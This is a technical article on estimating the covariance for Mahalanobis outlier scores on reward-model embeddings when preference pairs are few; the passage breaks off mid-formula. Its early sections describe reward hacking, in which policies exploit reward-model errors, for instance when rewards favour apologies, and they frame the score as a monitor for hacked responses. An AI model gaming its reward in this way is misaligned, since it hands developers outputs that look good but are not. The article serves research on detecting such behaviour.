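# Estimating the covariance for Mahalanobis outlier scores on reward models when preference data are few

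## The Mahalanobis score and the data it needs

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a cloud of other points, in units of the cloud's spread. P. C. Mahalanobis introduced it in 1936, and it is still a standard tool for finding outliers. Researchers also apply it to reward models, which grade a language model's responses during training. If a response's internal representation lies far from those of the reward model's training responses, its grade deserves less trust. Computing the distance requires a covariance matrix. For a typical open reward model, that matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, but some reward models are trained on only a couple of thousand comparisons.

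### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y) that estimates how good the response is. Developers usually build one from a language model. In the common design, which *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes, they remove the output step that turns the network's final vector into next-word probabilities, take the vector at the response's end token, and multiply it by a column of learned weights to get the reward. That vector, z, is the response's embedding. Its length p is the hidden size of the base language model.

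The training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the one that the annotator chose. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a loss of log 2, about 0.693, and the loss approaches zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Only the difference enters, so the reward scale has no meaningful zero, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Nor does a high reward come with any indication of how much data lies behind it.

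Developers then optimise a language model, the policy, against these rewards. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the policy's weights to raise the average reward. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the weights unchanged, draw N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Both procedures search for responses with high rewards, and a response can get a high reward either because it is good or because the reward model overestimates its quality. The harder the search, the more of these errors it finds, a problem usually called reward hacking. A good fit to the preference data does not prevent this, because the reward model must stay reliable in the regions that optimisation reaches, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues.

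Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect with best-of-N sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a harder reasoning set, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The errors behind such declines can be simple. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), one reward model learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the policy exploited this. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, paired good answers with flawed ones of the same length and structure. When the flawed version was a legal answer with caveats such as "likely" and "generally" removed, one open reward model scored the good version higher in only 21% of pairs.

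### Distance as a warning

If a reward model's errors lie mostly where its training data are thin, a response's distance from those data is a useful warning that its reward may be wrong. Developers commonly use this distance in two ways. They can flag a response as an outlier when its distance passes a threshold, then discard it or have someone read it. Or they can subtract a penalty from the reward r(x, y) and optimise r(x, y) − λu(x, y), where u grows with the distance and λ sets the penalty's weight.

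Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, do both with the Mahalanobis distance. They report that hacked responses are consistently outliers, though they measure this in a small learned space, not on the raw embedding. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a softer variant in robotics. Its reward for a robot's progress relies more on a learned estimate in familiar states and falls back on a conservative comparison with expert demonstrations when the Mahalanobis distance is large.

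Yu and colleagues tested a penalty in which u is the error of a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's hidden state on typical responses. Like the Mahalanobis distance, though computed differently, this error measures how unusual a response is. GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 was 81.1% with the penalty and 71.5% without it. Selecting by the penalty alone, with no reward, gave 80.3%. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding unusual responses, and the reward model added little, which suggests that it was a poor guide to these problems.

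The Mahalanobis distance is attractive because it takes little compute. It uses one existing reward model and needs no retraining. The most common uncertainty estimate for reward models, according to *RewardUQ*, is the disagreement among an ensemble of them, which requires training several models, or at least several output heads. At p = 4,096, scoring a response with the Mahalanobis distance takes about 17 million multiplications on top of the forward pass already needed for the reward. That is roughly a five-hundredth of what an 8-billion-parameter model needs for a single token.

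It is not a complete defence, however. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with different degrees of conservatism. The more conservative policies produced responses closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet the ensemble's uncertainty about those responses went up. The experiment used cosine distance, which compares only the angles of vectors and ignores covariance, so it does not establish how a Mahalanobis score would have behaved. But it clearly shows that a response can be near the training data without its reward being trustworthy. The score will probably also miss the legal answers without caveats, since they differ from the good answers by only a few words and their embeddings are unlikely to lie far out. A small distance is therefore much weaker evidence for trusting a reward than a large distance is for doubting it.

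### From distance to score

Fitting the score takes a reference set: n responses, ideally from the reward model's own training data, with their embeddings. The mean μ is the average embedding. The covariance Σ is a p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j measures how features i and j vary together; the diagonal holds the variances of the single features. Nobody knows the true Σ, so in practice the sample covariance takes its place:

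S = (1/(n − 1)) ∑ᵢ (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The Mahalanobis score of a new embedding z is the squared distance

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The inverse in the middle is easier to understand one direction at a time. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix only stretches, so that Σv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight above; both notations are standard.) For a covariance matrix, the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_p are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. Inverting Σ keeps the eigenvectors and replaces each λⱼ with 1/λⱼ. The score therefore becomes a plain sum, the form that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, use to analyse outlier detection in image, text and genomics models:

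d² = ∑ⱼ (vⱼᵀ(z − μ))² / λⱼ.

For each direction, take the deviation from the mean, square it, divide by the variance, and add up the results. (With a classifier, Ren and colleagues fit one mean per class and take the smallest distance. A reward model has no classes, so one mean will do.)

Here is a small example with p = 2. Let the mean be (0, 0), let both features have variance 5, and let their covariance be 4. The features mostly rise and fall together, so the cloud is a long ellipse along the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 9 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Now take two responses:

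| Response | Embedding | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis score d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 18 / 9 = 2 |
| B | (2.5, −2.5) | 3.54 | 12.5 / 1 = 12.5 |

Response A is farther from the mean in ordinary distance, but B has a much higher Mahalanobis score because it departs from the mean in a direction where the reference responses hardly vary. If the cloud of reference responses is Gaussian, only 1% of ordinary responses score above 9.21, so a 1% threshold flags B but not A.

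Now suppose the reference set is small and we estimate the smaller variance as 2 instead of 1. B's score drops to 6.25, so B also passes. If we estimate the variance as 0.5, B scores 25. Because the score divides by the eigenvalues, errors in the small ones distort it most in absolute terms.

For responses from the reference distribution, each direction contributes 1 to the score on average, so the average score is p. In the common design with a single column of weights, the reward depends on only one direction of the embedding. An embedding can move any distance at right angles to that direction without changing the reward, but the score will still rise. At p = 4,096, nearly all the directions that contribute to the score therefore have no direct effect on the reward. They may still carry indirect evidence that a response is unfamiliar, which is the premise of the method, but each one needs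 a variance estimate.

### Millions of entries, thousands of responses

A covariance matrix is symmetric, so in p dimensions it has p(p + 1)/2 free entries. Liu, Bo and colleagues list the hidden sizes of eight open reward models, which gives the following counts:

| Hidden size p | Free entries in the covariance | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 524,800 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) |
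| 2,048 | 2,098,176 | InternLM2-reward (1.8B) |
| 3,072 | 4,720,128 | GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B), Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) |
| 4,096 | 8,390,656 | RM-Mistral (7B), FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM (8B), Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) |
| 6,144 | 18,877,440 | InternLM2-reward (20B) |

Each response supplies p numbers, so estimating the covariance does not require eight million responses. The more useful figure is n/p, the number of responses per dimension. When n ≤ p, the sample covariance is singular, so it has no inverse and d² cannot be computed. When n is only slightly larger than p, the inverse exists but is very unreliable. It becomes reasonably reliable when n is many times p.

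Some reward models are trained on plentiful preference data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 26 million preference pairs, which they filtered from a pool of 40 million, mostly with automatic labelling. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports 2.4 million preference samples for the InternLM2 reward models and 80,000 pairs for the earlier Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1.

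Human-annotated datasets are smaller. NVIDIA lists 40,476 preference samples in its HelpSteer3 dataset, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) excludes the ties among them from reward model training. MultiPref, also human-annotated, has 10,461 comparisons, but *ResponseRank* (2025) removes the overlong ones, holds out 2,000 for testing and ignores ties, which are about a quarter of the annotations. That leaves about 5,800 pairs for training.

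Specialised datasets vary a great deal. The legal reward models in *LegalRewardBench* (2026) learned from about 39,000 pairs, most of them from judicial exam questions. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, trained a model to judge whether a response covers the relevant parties, facts, statutes and decisions, and had 2,244 pairs for it. Both teams started from Qwen3-8B, which also has a hidden size of 4,096. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, went lower still and drew 1,000 examples from larger datasets on purpose, to study reward modelling under scarcity. Putting n and p together, with two responses per pair:

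| Reward model | Preference pairs | p | Responses per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B version | 26,000,000 | 4,096 | 12,700 |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 2,400,000 | 6,144 | 780 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 80,000 | 4,096 | 39 |
| Legal model on exam questions and other legal queries | about 39,000 | 4,096 | 19 |
| Reward head on Llama-3.2-1B, from *OR Else* | 8,000 | 2,048 | 7.8 |
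| Legal model for parties, facts, statutes and decisions | 2,244 | 4,096 | 1.1 |
| Small network on Llama-3.1-8B embeddings | 1,000 | 4,096 | 0.5 |

The values in the last column are upper bounds, since pairs can share prompts and even responses. They range from thousands to below one, almost entirely because n varies. The base model fixes p even when the domain is narrow, so a team that fine-tunes an 8B model on a few thousand in-house comparisons still has all 4,096 dimensions.

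The covariance uses embeddings and no preference labels, so a developer can sample as many extra responses from the policy as available compute allows. Miao and colleagues do something similar when they measure distance from the responses of the policy before reinforcement learning. With these responses as the reference set, the score measures distance from the policy's usual output. It would not flag a response that is usual for the policy but resembles nothing in the reward model's training data.

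## Counting the independent data in a set of preference pairs

N preference pairs provide less information than 2N independent responses, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The table of reward models above counts two responses per pair, so it overstates the amount of independent data. If the prompt is about tenancy law, both embeddings will probably lie in whatever region the model uses for tenancy law, and the second one adds little information about how embeddings vary from topic to topic. The size of the overstatement depends on how strongly the two embeddings correlate and on which covariance matrix the developer computes, since the same pairs can yield several.

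### Three matrices from the same pairs

Each preference pair has two embeddings, z⁺ for the chosen response and z⁻ for the rejected one. The pooled covariance ignores the pairing and uses the deviation of each of the 2N embeddings from their overall mean. The within-prompt covariance uses each embedding's deviation from the mean of the responses to its own prompt, so anything the prompt contributes to both responses cancels. The difference covariance uses one vector per pair, z⁺ − z⁻.

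The rank of a covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which it shows any variation. Each vector adds at most one to the rank, and each mean estimated from the same data takes one away. With one pair per prompt, the limits are:

| Matrix | Largest rank | With 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 2N − 1 | 1,999 |
| Within prompts | N | 1,000 |
| Differences, mean not subtracted | N | 1,000 |
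| Differences, mean subtracted | N − 1 | 999 |

The rank of each matrix is at most p. With p = 4,096, 1,000 pairs leave the pooled matrix with no variation in about half of all directions, and the other matrices with none in about three quarters.

With two responses per prompt, each response deviates from the prompt mean by half the difference between them, in opposite directions. The within-prompt covariance is therefore exactly half the covariance of the differences, provided the latter is computed without subtracting the mean difference. Subtracting it would remove the average step from rejected to chosen, which the reward model learns to produce.

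Pairs can also share responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. Nine responses give 36 comparisons, but the differences between the responses span at most 8 directions. The team learned that such comparisons are not separate data when they shuffled them all into one dataset and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all comparisons from a prompt together in one batch element stopped the overfitting.

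The Mahalanobis score measures how closely a response resembles the reference responses, so the pooled matrix is the natural choice for it. The difference matrix describes how precisely the comparisons determine the reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses it to bound the error in a linear reward model's weights. The training loss depends only on reward differences, so a comparison carries no information about the weight of a feature that has the same value in both responses.

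*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton et al., 2024) also estimates the uncertainty of the reward, but it pools the chosen and rejected embeddings, without subtracting a mean, and adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix. This estimate can differ sharply from one based on the differences between chosen and rejected embeddings, in directions that encode the topic. Embeddings vary a lot in those directions, so the pooled matrix gives a low uncertainty, while the differences are close to zero and give a high uncertainty.

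### The covariance of differences

Suppose z⁺ and z⁻ have the same covariance Σ, and let C be the covariance between them, so that its entry in row i and column j measures how feature i of the chosen response varies with feature j of the rejected one. Expanding the covariance of the difference gives

Cov(z⁺ − z⁻) = Cov(z⁺) + Cov(z⁻) − C − Cᵀ = 2Σ − C − Cᵀ.

If the two responses were independent, C would be zero and the result would be 2Σ. If they correlate equally in every direction, C = ρΣ and the result is 2(1 − ρ)Σ. At ρ = 0.8 that is 0.4Σ, a fifth of the value under independence.

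Miao and colleagues rely on the independent case in an appendix, where they aim to show that their penalty follows from a cautious treatment of uncertain rewards. The penalty is a Mahalanobis distance from the responses of the supervised model (the policy before reinforcement learning). They start from a bound on the error in the reward weights, measured with the difference matrix. To replace that matrix with the supervised model's covariance, they assume that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from the supervised model and that the features have mean zero. The cross terms then vanish, and the difference matrix is about twice that covariance.

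The independence assumption does not hold for responses to a shared prompt. Two samples from a policy are independent given the prompt, but across a dataset they vary together because both depend on the prompt. The cross terms vanish only if the mean embedding is zero for every prompt, which an overall mean of zero does not guarantee.

If C = ρΣ, assuming independence gets only the penalty's scale wrong. At ρ = 0.8 the squared error bound, expressed in the supervised covariance, is five times what independence implies, so the penalty should be √5, or about 2.2, times as large. Tuning the penalty's weight can correct this. But if the correlation differs between directions, the penalty has the wrong shape, and no single weight can fix it. The InfoRM reward model compresses the embedding to discard information irrelevant to preference, which probably removes part of the prompt's influence and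 lowers ρ. Because the team fits the score directly to supervised responses, the flaw affects the theoretical justification but not the experiments.

For anyone who does estimate Σ as half the difference covariance, the error changes which responses get flagged. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with variance 9 along (1, 1), variance 1 along (1, −1) and a 1% threshold of 9.21:

| Covariance used | Score of A | Score of B | Flagged |
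|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, Σ | 2 | 12.5 | B |
| Half the differences, ρ = 0.8 in both directions | 10 | 62.5 | A and B |
| Half the differences, ρ = 0.95 along (1, 1) and 0.2 along (1, −1) | 40 | 15.6 | A and B |

In the last row, even the ranking reverses. The long direction might encode the topic. The two responses in a pair would then differ little along it, so an ordinary change of topic would look extreme compared with the differences within pairs.

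### How strongly paired responses correlate

The value 0.8 is only an illustration, and published measurements don't determine the real one. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares neuron activations on the chosen and the rejected response in reward models built on GPT-2 and other small language models, and finds root-mean-square differences between 0.0023 and 0.0082. Converting such a difference to a correlation ρ also requires the feature's spread across prompts, because the mean squared difference of a feature with variance σ² is 2(1 − ρ)σ² when the two means are equal. A difference of 0.0026 implies ρ = 0.97 if the feature's standard deviation is 0.01, but only about 0.16 if it is 0.002.

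The correlation also depends on the task. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) measured the final-layer distance between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Reasoning pairs, such as correct code beside code with one logical error, were the closest together. Safety pairs, where one response may refuse and the other comply, were much farther apart. A dataset of coding comparisons therefore probably has fewer independent responses than a safety dataset with the same number of pairs.

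A developer can estimate an average ρ for their own data as 1 − tr(D)/(2 tr(S)), where D is the difference covariance, S is the pooled covariance, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. This requires no matrix inverse. Repeating the calculation for individual directions shows in which ones the prompt dominates.

### What N pairs are worth

How much does the correlation cost when the goal is the pooled covariance? Consider one direction, with known mean zero and Gaussian data. Each pair supplies two values a and b with variance σ² and correlation ρ, and the variance estimate is the average of all 2N squares. For Gaussian values, Var(a²) = 2σ⁴ and Cov(a², b²) = 2ρ²σ⁴, so that

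Var(a² + b²) = 2σ⁴ + 2σ⁴ + 2 · 2ρ²σ⁴ = 4σ⁴(1 + ρ²).

Summing over N pairs and dividing by (2N)² gives the estimate a variance of σ⁴(1 + ρ²)/N. With n independent values it would be 2σ⁴/n. Setting the two equal yields the effective number of responses:

n_eff = 2N/(1 + ρ²).

For N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 2,000/1.64, or about 1,220. Even at ρ = 1 it is N, so correlation within pairs can reduce it by at most half. Estimating the mean from the same responses lowers it by less than two more.

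Correlation within pairs reduces the effective sample size more for a mean than for a variance. For a mean, the correlation matrix that *Effective Sample Size* uses for sibling pairs in genetic studies leads to 2N/(1 + ρ), or about 1,110 here. The formula for a variance has ρ² in place of ρ because a variance depends on squared values, and the squares of two Gaussian variables correlate at ρ².

With K responses per prompt, the effective number per prompt becomes K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ²) for a variance. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, contrasts this expression with the one for a mean, K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the latter for repeated attempts by a language model at one question. At ρ = 0.8:

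| Responses per prompt | Comparisons | Effective number for a mean | Effective number for a variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.25 | 1.56 |

Sampling more responses to the same prompts soon stops helping in directions where the prompt accounts for most of the variation. Extra samples are still useful where ρ is only 0.2, because each prompt can contribute the equivalent of up to 25 independent data points to a variance estimate.

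Weak correlation across a whole dataset can reduce the effective sample size more than strong correlation within pairs. *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?* (2009) considers a covariance estimated from 20,426 genes with a root-mean-square correlation of 0.241. The formula above, with all the genes as a single group, gives an effective sample size of 17.2. If 2,000 responses had a root-mean-square correlation of 0.05, perhaps because many prompts came from a few templates, their effective sample size would be about 330. It is therefore safer to count prompts, or even families of prompts, and to split off held-out data by the same unit.

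The legal reward model with 2,244 pairs had 1.1 responses per dimension in the earlier table. At ρ = 0.8, that is equivalent to about 0.67 independent responses per dimension. Its pooled sample covariance may still be invertible, because 4,488 distinct responses can span all 4,096 dimensions, but it will be less precise than an estimate from 4,488 independent responses. Its difference covariance has rank at most 2,244, so it cannot be inverted.

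### Effective rank

So far p has stood for the difficulty of the estimate. If a few directions hold most of the variance, though, p overstates how hard it is to estimate those directions. The effective rank takes this into account:

r = tr(Σ)/λ_max,

the sum of all eigenvalues divided by the largest. It equals p when all eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dominates. Bunea and Xiao (2012), in *On the sample covariance matrix estimator of reduced effective rank population matrices*, prove that the sample covariance can be accurate even when p exceeds n, as long as r is small enough. For Gaussian data, a result quoted in *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) shows that r/n alone determines the size of the error relative to the largest eigenvalue.

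Suppose the eigenvalues at p = 4,096 fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The effective rank r is then only 8.9. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error with 1,220 effective responses is around √(8.9/1,220), or 9% of the largest eigenvalue. But the twelfth eigenvalue is only 8% of the largest, and the last is 0.02%, so the bound guarantees very little beyond the first dozen directions. A low effective rank therefore helps methods that rely on the directions with large eigenvalues, but it does not make the inverse reliable for the Mahalanobis score, which divides by all 4,096 eigenvalues.

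### Adding responses without labels

Unlabelled responses can make up for a shortage of pairs. Getting ten effective responses per dimension at p = 4,096 takes about 41,000 generations, and as many passes through the reward model, if each response has a new, unrelated prompt. Sampling more responses to 1,000 existing prompts would never give more than about 1,560 effective responses in a direction where ρ = 0.8.

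The extra responses also change what "far" means. If a fraction q of the reference set comes from the policy, the covariance of the mixture is

(1 − q)Σ₁ + qΣ₂ + q(1 − q)(μ₂ − μ₁)(μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀ,

where μ₁ and Σ₁ describe the preference responses and μ₂ and Σ₂ the policy's. The last term turns the gap between the two groups into ordinary variance. Take one direction in which both groups have variance 1, with means 0 and 5, and mix them equally. A response at 5 scores 25 against the preference data alone, well above the 1% threshold of 6.63 for one direction. Against the mixture, which has mean 2.5 and variance 7.25, it scores 0.86 and passes.

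One remedy is to subtract each group's own mean before pooling the deviations, while still measuring distance from the preference mean. The response at 5 then scores 25 again. This works only if both groups vary in roughly the same way around their means. If the policy's responses vary more than the preference responses, outliers will score too low. The extra responses should also come from the policy before optimisation, since a policy that has already learned to exploit the reward model would add hacked responses to the reference set.

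An outlier score can also use the mean without the covariance, since the mean can be estimated from far less data. *Pessimism's Paradox* measures each new response's cosine distance from the centroid, or average embedding, of a reference set whose size is the square root of the number of training examples. With 50,000 training examples, the reference set would have 224 members. If they are independent, the centroid's typical error is about a fifteenth of a typical response's distance from the true mean, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

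The drop in distance was small, from about 0.175 for the least conservative of three policies to 0.163 for the most conservative, while the ensemble's disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This is weak evidence for a trend, since three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. The paper also concludes that conservative training pushes responses out of the training distribution, which contradicts the measured distances. A reference set of this size, 224 examples, would be far too small for a Mahalanobis score because its covariance would have rank at most 223 in an embedding with 2,048 dimensions.

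## What goes wrong when the covariance is fitted to too few responses

When the reference set has fewer responses than the embedding has dimensions, the fitted covariance has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives every reference response the same score. This follows from algebra and holds for almost any data. When the set has somewhat more responses than dimensions, ordinary new responses score far too high, though this result depends on how the embeddings are distributed.

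### Fewer responses than dimensions

Because the mean is estimated from the same n responses, the sample covariance S has rank at most n − 1. With p = 4,096 and n = 2,000, that leaves at least 2,097 unseen directions, in which the reference responses do not vary. S has eigenvalue zero in these directions, so computing the score would require dividing by zero.

Rounding errors often turn the covariance's zero eigenvalues into tiny positive or negative numbers. An ordinary inversion routine may then run without an error and return enormous or even negative scores. Developers can instead use the pseudo-inverse, which uses 1/λ for every nonzero eigenvalue and replaces 1/0 with zero. The score then ignores directions in which the fitted responses don't vary.

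To see what this does to the reference set, write the deviations from the mean, zᵢ − μ, as the rows of an n × p matrix X, so that S = XᵀX/(n − 1). With ⁺ for the pseudo-inverse, the reference scores are the diagonal entries of

X S⁺ Xᵀ = (n − 1)P, where P = X(XᵀX)⁺Xᵀ.

P is a projection. It takes any list of n numbers to the nearest list that a weighted sum of the columns of X can produce. Every column sums to zero, because the mean has gone. Suppose that p ≥ n − 1 and that the responses are in general position, meaning that their deviations span the full n − 1 directions. The columns can then produce every list that sums to zero. The nearest such list is the original minus its average, so P has 1 − 1/n in every diagonal entry, and each reference response scores

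(n − 1)(1 − 1/n) = (n − 1)²/n.

Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, prove this result and say they could not find it in the earlier literature, although the distance had been in use for more than 70 years. They also show that no member of a reference set can score higher than (n − 1)²/n, for any n and p. When p ≥ n − 1, every member gets this maximum score.

When the covariance is fitted to too few responses, those responses all get the same score, however far apart they are, unless some are repeated. For example, three responses with embeddings (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 30) each score 4/3, and they still do if the third is moved to (0, 3,000,000). With 2,000 responses in 4,096 dimensions, each scores 1,998.0005. A developer cannot use these scores to find bad data in the reference set, and their 99th percentile equals their minimum. If a response occurs k times among the n responses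 and the distinct responses are otherwise in general position, it scores (n − 1)(1/k − 1/n), so a response that occurs twice gets about half the usual score.

For new responses, the problem is different, because the score leaves out any deviation in unseen directions, those in which the reference responses don't vary. Suppose the three responses above had a third feature, equal to zero in all of them. A new response that matched their mean in the first two features and had 1,000 in the third would score zero. That is lower than the score of any reference response, although nothing in the reference set resembles the new one. Real responses usually deviate in both seen and unseen directions. If all the true variances were equal, the score at n = 2,000 would leave out about 51% of an ordinary response's squared deviation.

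How much this matters depends on where the outliers lie. Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested it in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, using requests to chatbots and voice assistants. The outliers were requests of a kind the system did not know. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with p = 768, on five examples of each known kind, and varied only the number of requests used to estimate the covariance. The AUROC, the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random ordinary request, rose from 85.0% with 60 requests to 98.9% with about 30,000.

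Most of the gain came within the first 400 requests, when the sample still had no variation in at least 369 of the 768 directions, so most of the gain did not depend on covering every direction. Fine-tuning a classifier probably concentrates the useful variation in a few directions, which even a small sample covers. Training a reward model on preferences may do something similar, but hacked responses need not differ from normal ones in those same directions.

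### Data piling

The equal scores are closely related to complete data piling in classification. Carmichael and Marron (2017) describe this in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*. Along certain directions, all members of one class project to a single value and all members of the other class to another. Multiplying the difference of the class means by the pseudo-inverse of the covariance gives the direction with the widest gap between the two piles. Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022) note in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* that piling occurs for any data when p > n. However, new data from the same source generally do not pile up along the same direction.

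If weighted sums of the columns of X can produce every list that sums to zero, as in the proof above, they can produce the list with +1 for each chosen response and −1 for each rejected one. With 1,000 preference pairs and p = 4,096, there is therefore a direction along which all the chosen responses project to one point and all the rejected ones to another. Shuffling the labels at random doesn't change this, so a linear reward head on fixed embeddings can fit such a dataset perfectly without learning anything about quality.

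Piling also helps explain why the scores are equal. A response's Mahalanobis score is its largest squared z-score along any direction in which the reference set varies. When p ≥ n − 1, each reference response has a direction along which the other n − 1 responses all project to a single point, separate from its own. Its squared z-score along that direction is (n − 1)²/n, the largest possible in a set of n, so every reference response gets this same score.

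Methods that search for projections where outliers stand out can flag many ordinary points when variables far outnumber samples. Pires and Branco tried five outlier detectors on measurements of 2,000 genes in 40 tumour samples, and one of them, ROBPCA, flagged 10 samples. They then simulated 500 Gaussian datasets with the same means and covariances and no planted outliers. ROBPCA flagged a median of 12 samples, at a setting that should have flagged about one of the 40. With five genes, the median was 2. Pires and Branco also prove that when the number of variables is at least n − 1, where n is the number of samples, every two-dimensional arrangement of the points matches some projection of the data, up to stretching and shearing. A plot in which the hacked responses form a separate group is therefore weak evidence if someone chose the projection using those same responses.

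### More responses than dimensions

Once n exceeds p, the inverse normally exists, and the trouble becomes one of size. Suppose that the reference embeddings are independent Gaussian vectors. Then (n − 1)S follows a Wishart distribution, the matrix counterpart of the chi-square, as Bhattacharyya, Chattopadhyay and Basu (2024), in *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics*, explain. Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, who needed the mean of the inverse for judging weather forecasts, give it as

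E[S⁻¹] = (n − 1)/(n − p − 2) · Σ⁻¹, for n > p + 2.

The factor in front reflects overfitting. A linear regression of one feature on the other p − 1 leaves some variance unexplained, and this variance is the reciprocal of the feature's diagonal entry in the inverse covariance. With few responses, the regression fits noise and leaves too little variance, which makes the diagonal entry too large. The ratio of the leftover variance to its true value, multiplied by n − 1, follows a chi-square distribution with n − p degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-square variable with ν degrees of freedom has mean 1/(ν − 2), which gives the denominator n − p − 2.

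Now take a fresh ordinary response z. Its deviation from the estimated mean has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ, where the 1/n comes from the error in the mean. For Gaussian data the estimated mean and S are independent, so the averages multiply:

E[d²] = (1 + 1/n) · (n − 1)/(n − p − 2) · tr(Σ⁻¹Σ) = (1 + 1/n) p (n − 1)/(n − p − 2).

The reference responses' own scores, by contrast, average exactly p(n − 1)/n for any data with an invertible S. This is because the n scores add up to (n − 1) times the trace of P, and the trace of a projection is its rank, here p.

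The table gives both averages for p = 128. When n < p, the scores use the pseudo-inverse, and the average for fresh responses is (1 + 1/n)(n − 1)²/(p − n). This formula follows from the same argument with responses and dimensions swapped, but it also requires the true variances to be equal.

| Reference responses n | Average score, reference responses | Average score, fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
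| 32 | 30 | 10 |
| 64 | 62 | 63 |
| 120 | 118 | 1,785 |
| 140 | 127 | 1,792 |
| 256 | 127.5 | 260 |
| 512 | 127.8 | 172 |
| 2,000 | 127.9 | 137 |

With the true covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response would average 128. When the covariance is fitted to n = 256 responses, that average rises to 260, but the reference responses still average 127.5, so checking the fit only on the reference set will miss the problem. The standard 1% threshold for a Gaussian in 128 dimensions is 168, and nearly every ordinary new response would exceed it.

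The average score becomes very large near n = p, so adding data can make the scores worse before it makes them better. The peak may be milder on real embeddings. On CLINC150, a dataset of 150 kinds of request, Talur and colleagues fitted the covariance to 750 requests in 768 dimensions, almost exactly at the peak, and still got an AUROC of 94.3%. But AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it doesn't change when the scores of ordinary requests and outliers are inflated alike.

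Some of the damage does affect the ranking, however. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) sets out Hotelling's T², a test statistic with the same form as the Mahalanobis score. Its exact distribution therefore gives the distribution of scores for new responses. At p = 128 and n = 256, the standard deviation of these scores is about 47, compared with 16 under the true covariance. An outlier that would score 200 under the true covariance is 4.5 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. With the estimated covariance, it scores about 406 on average, which is only 3.1 standard deviations above the corresponding average.

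Multiplying all scores by (n − p − 2)/(n − 1) brings their average close to the correct value but doesn't change their ranking. Leutbecher and Baran tested a correction that includes this factor on real weather forecasts with 8 to 100 ensemble members. The corrected results were very close across ensemble sizes, even though weather is only roughly Gaussian. Their vectors had at most 12 entries, so the test is weak evidence about how the correction performs in thousands of dimensions.

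The formula for n > p does not contain the true covariance, so a low effective rank gives no protection. If the embeddings are Gaussian, fitting the covariance to 256 responses in 128 dimensions doubles the average score, whether one direction holds most of the variance or all directions share it equally.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The eigenvalues of S show where the inflation comes from. Suppose that every true eigenvalue is 1, and let n and p grow while their ratio γ = p/n stays fixed at or below 1. The sample eigenvalues do not settle at 1. They spread out over a fixed interval, with a density that El Karoui (2018), in *Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory*, gives as

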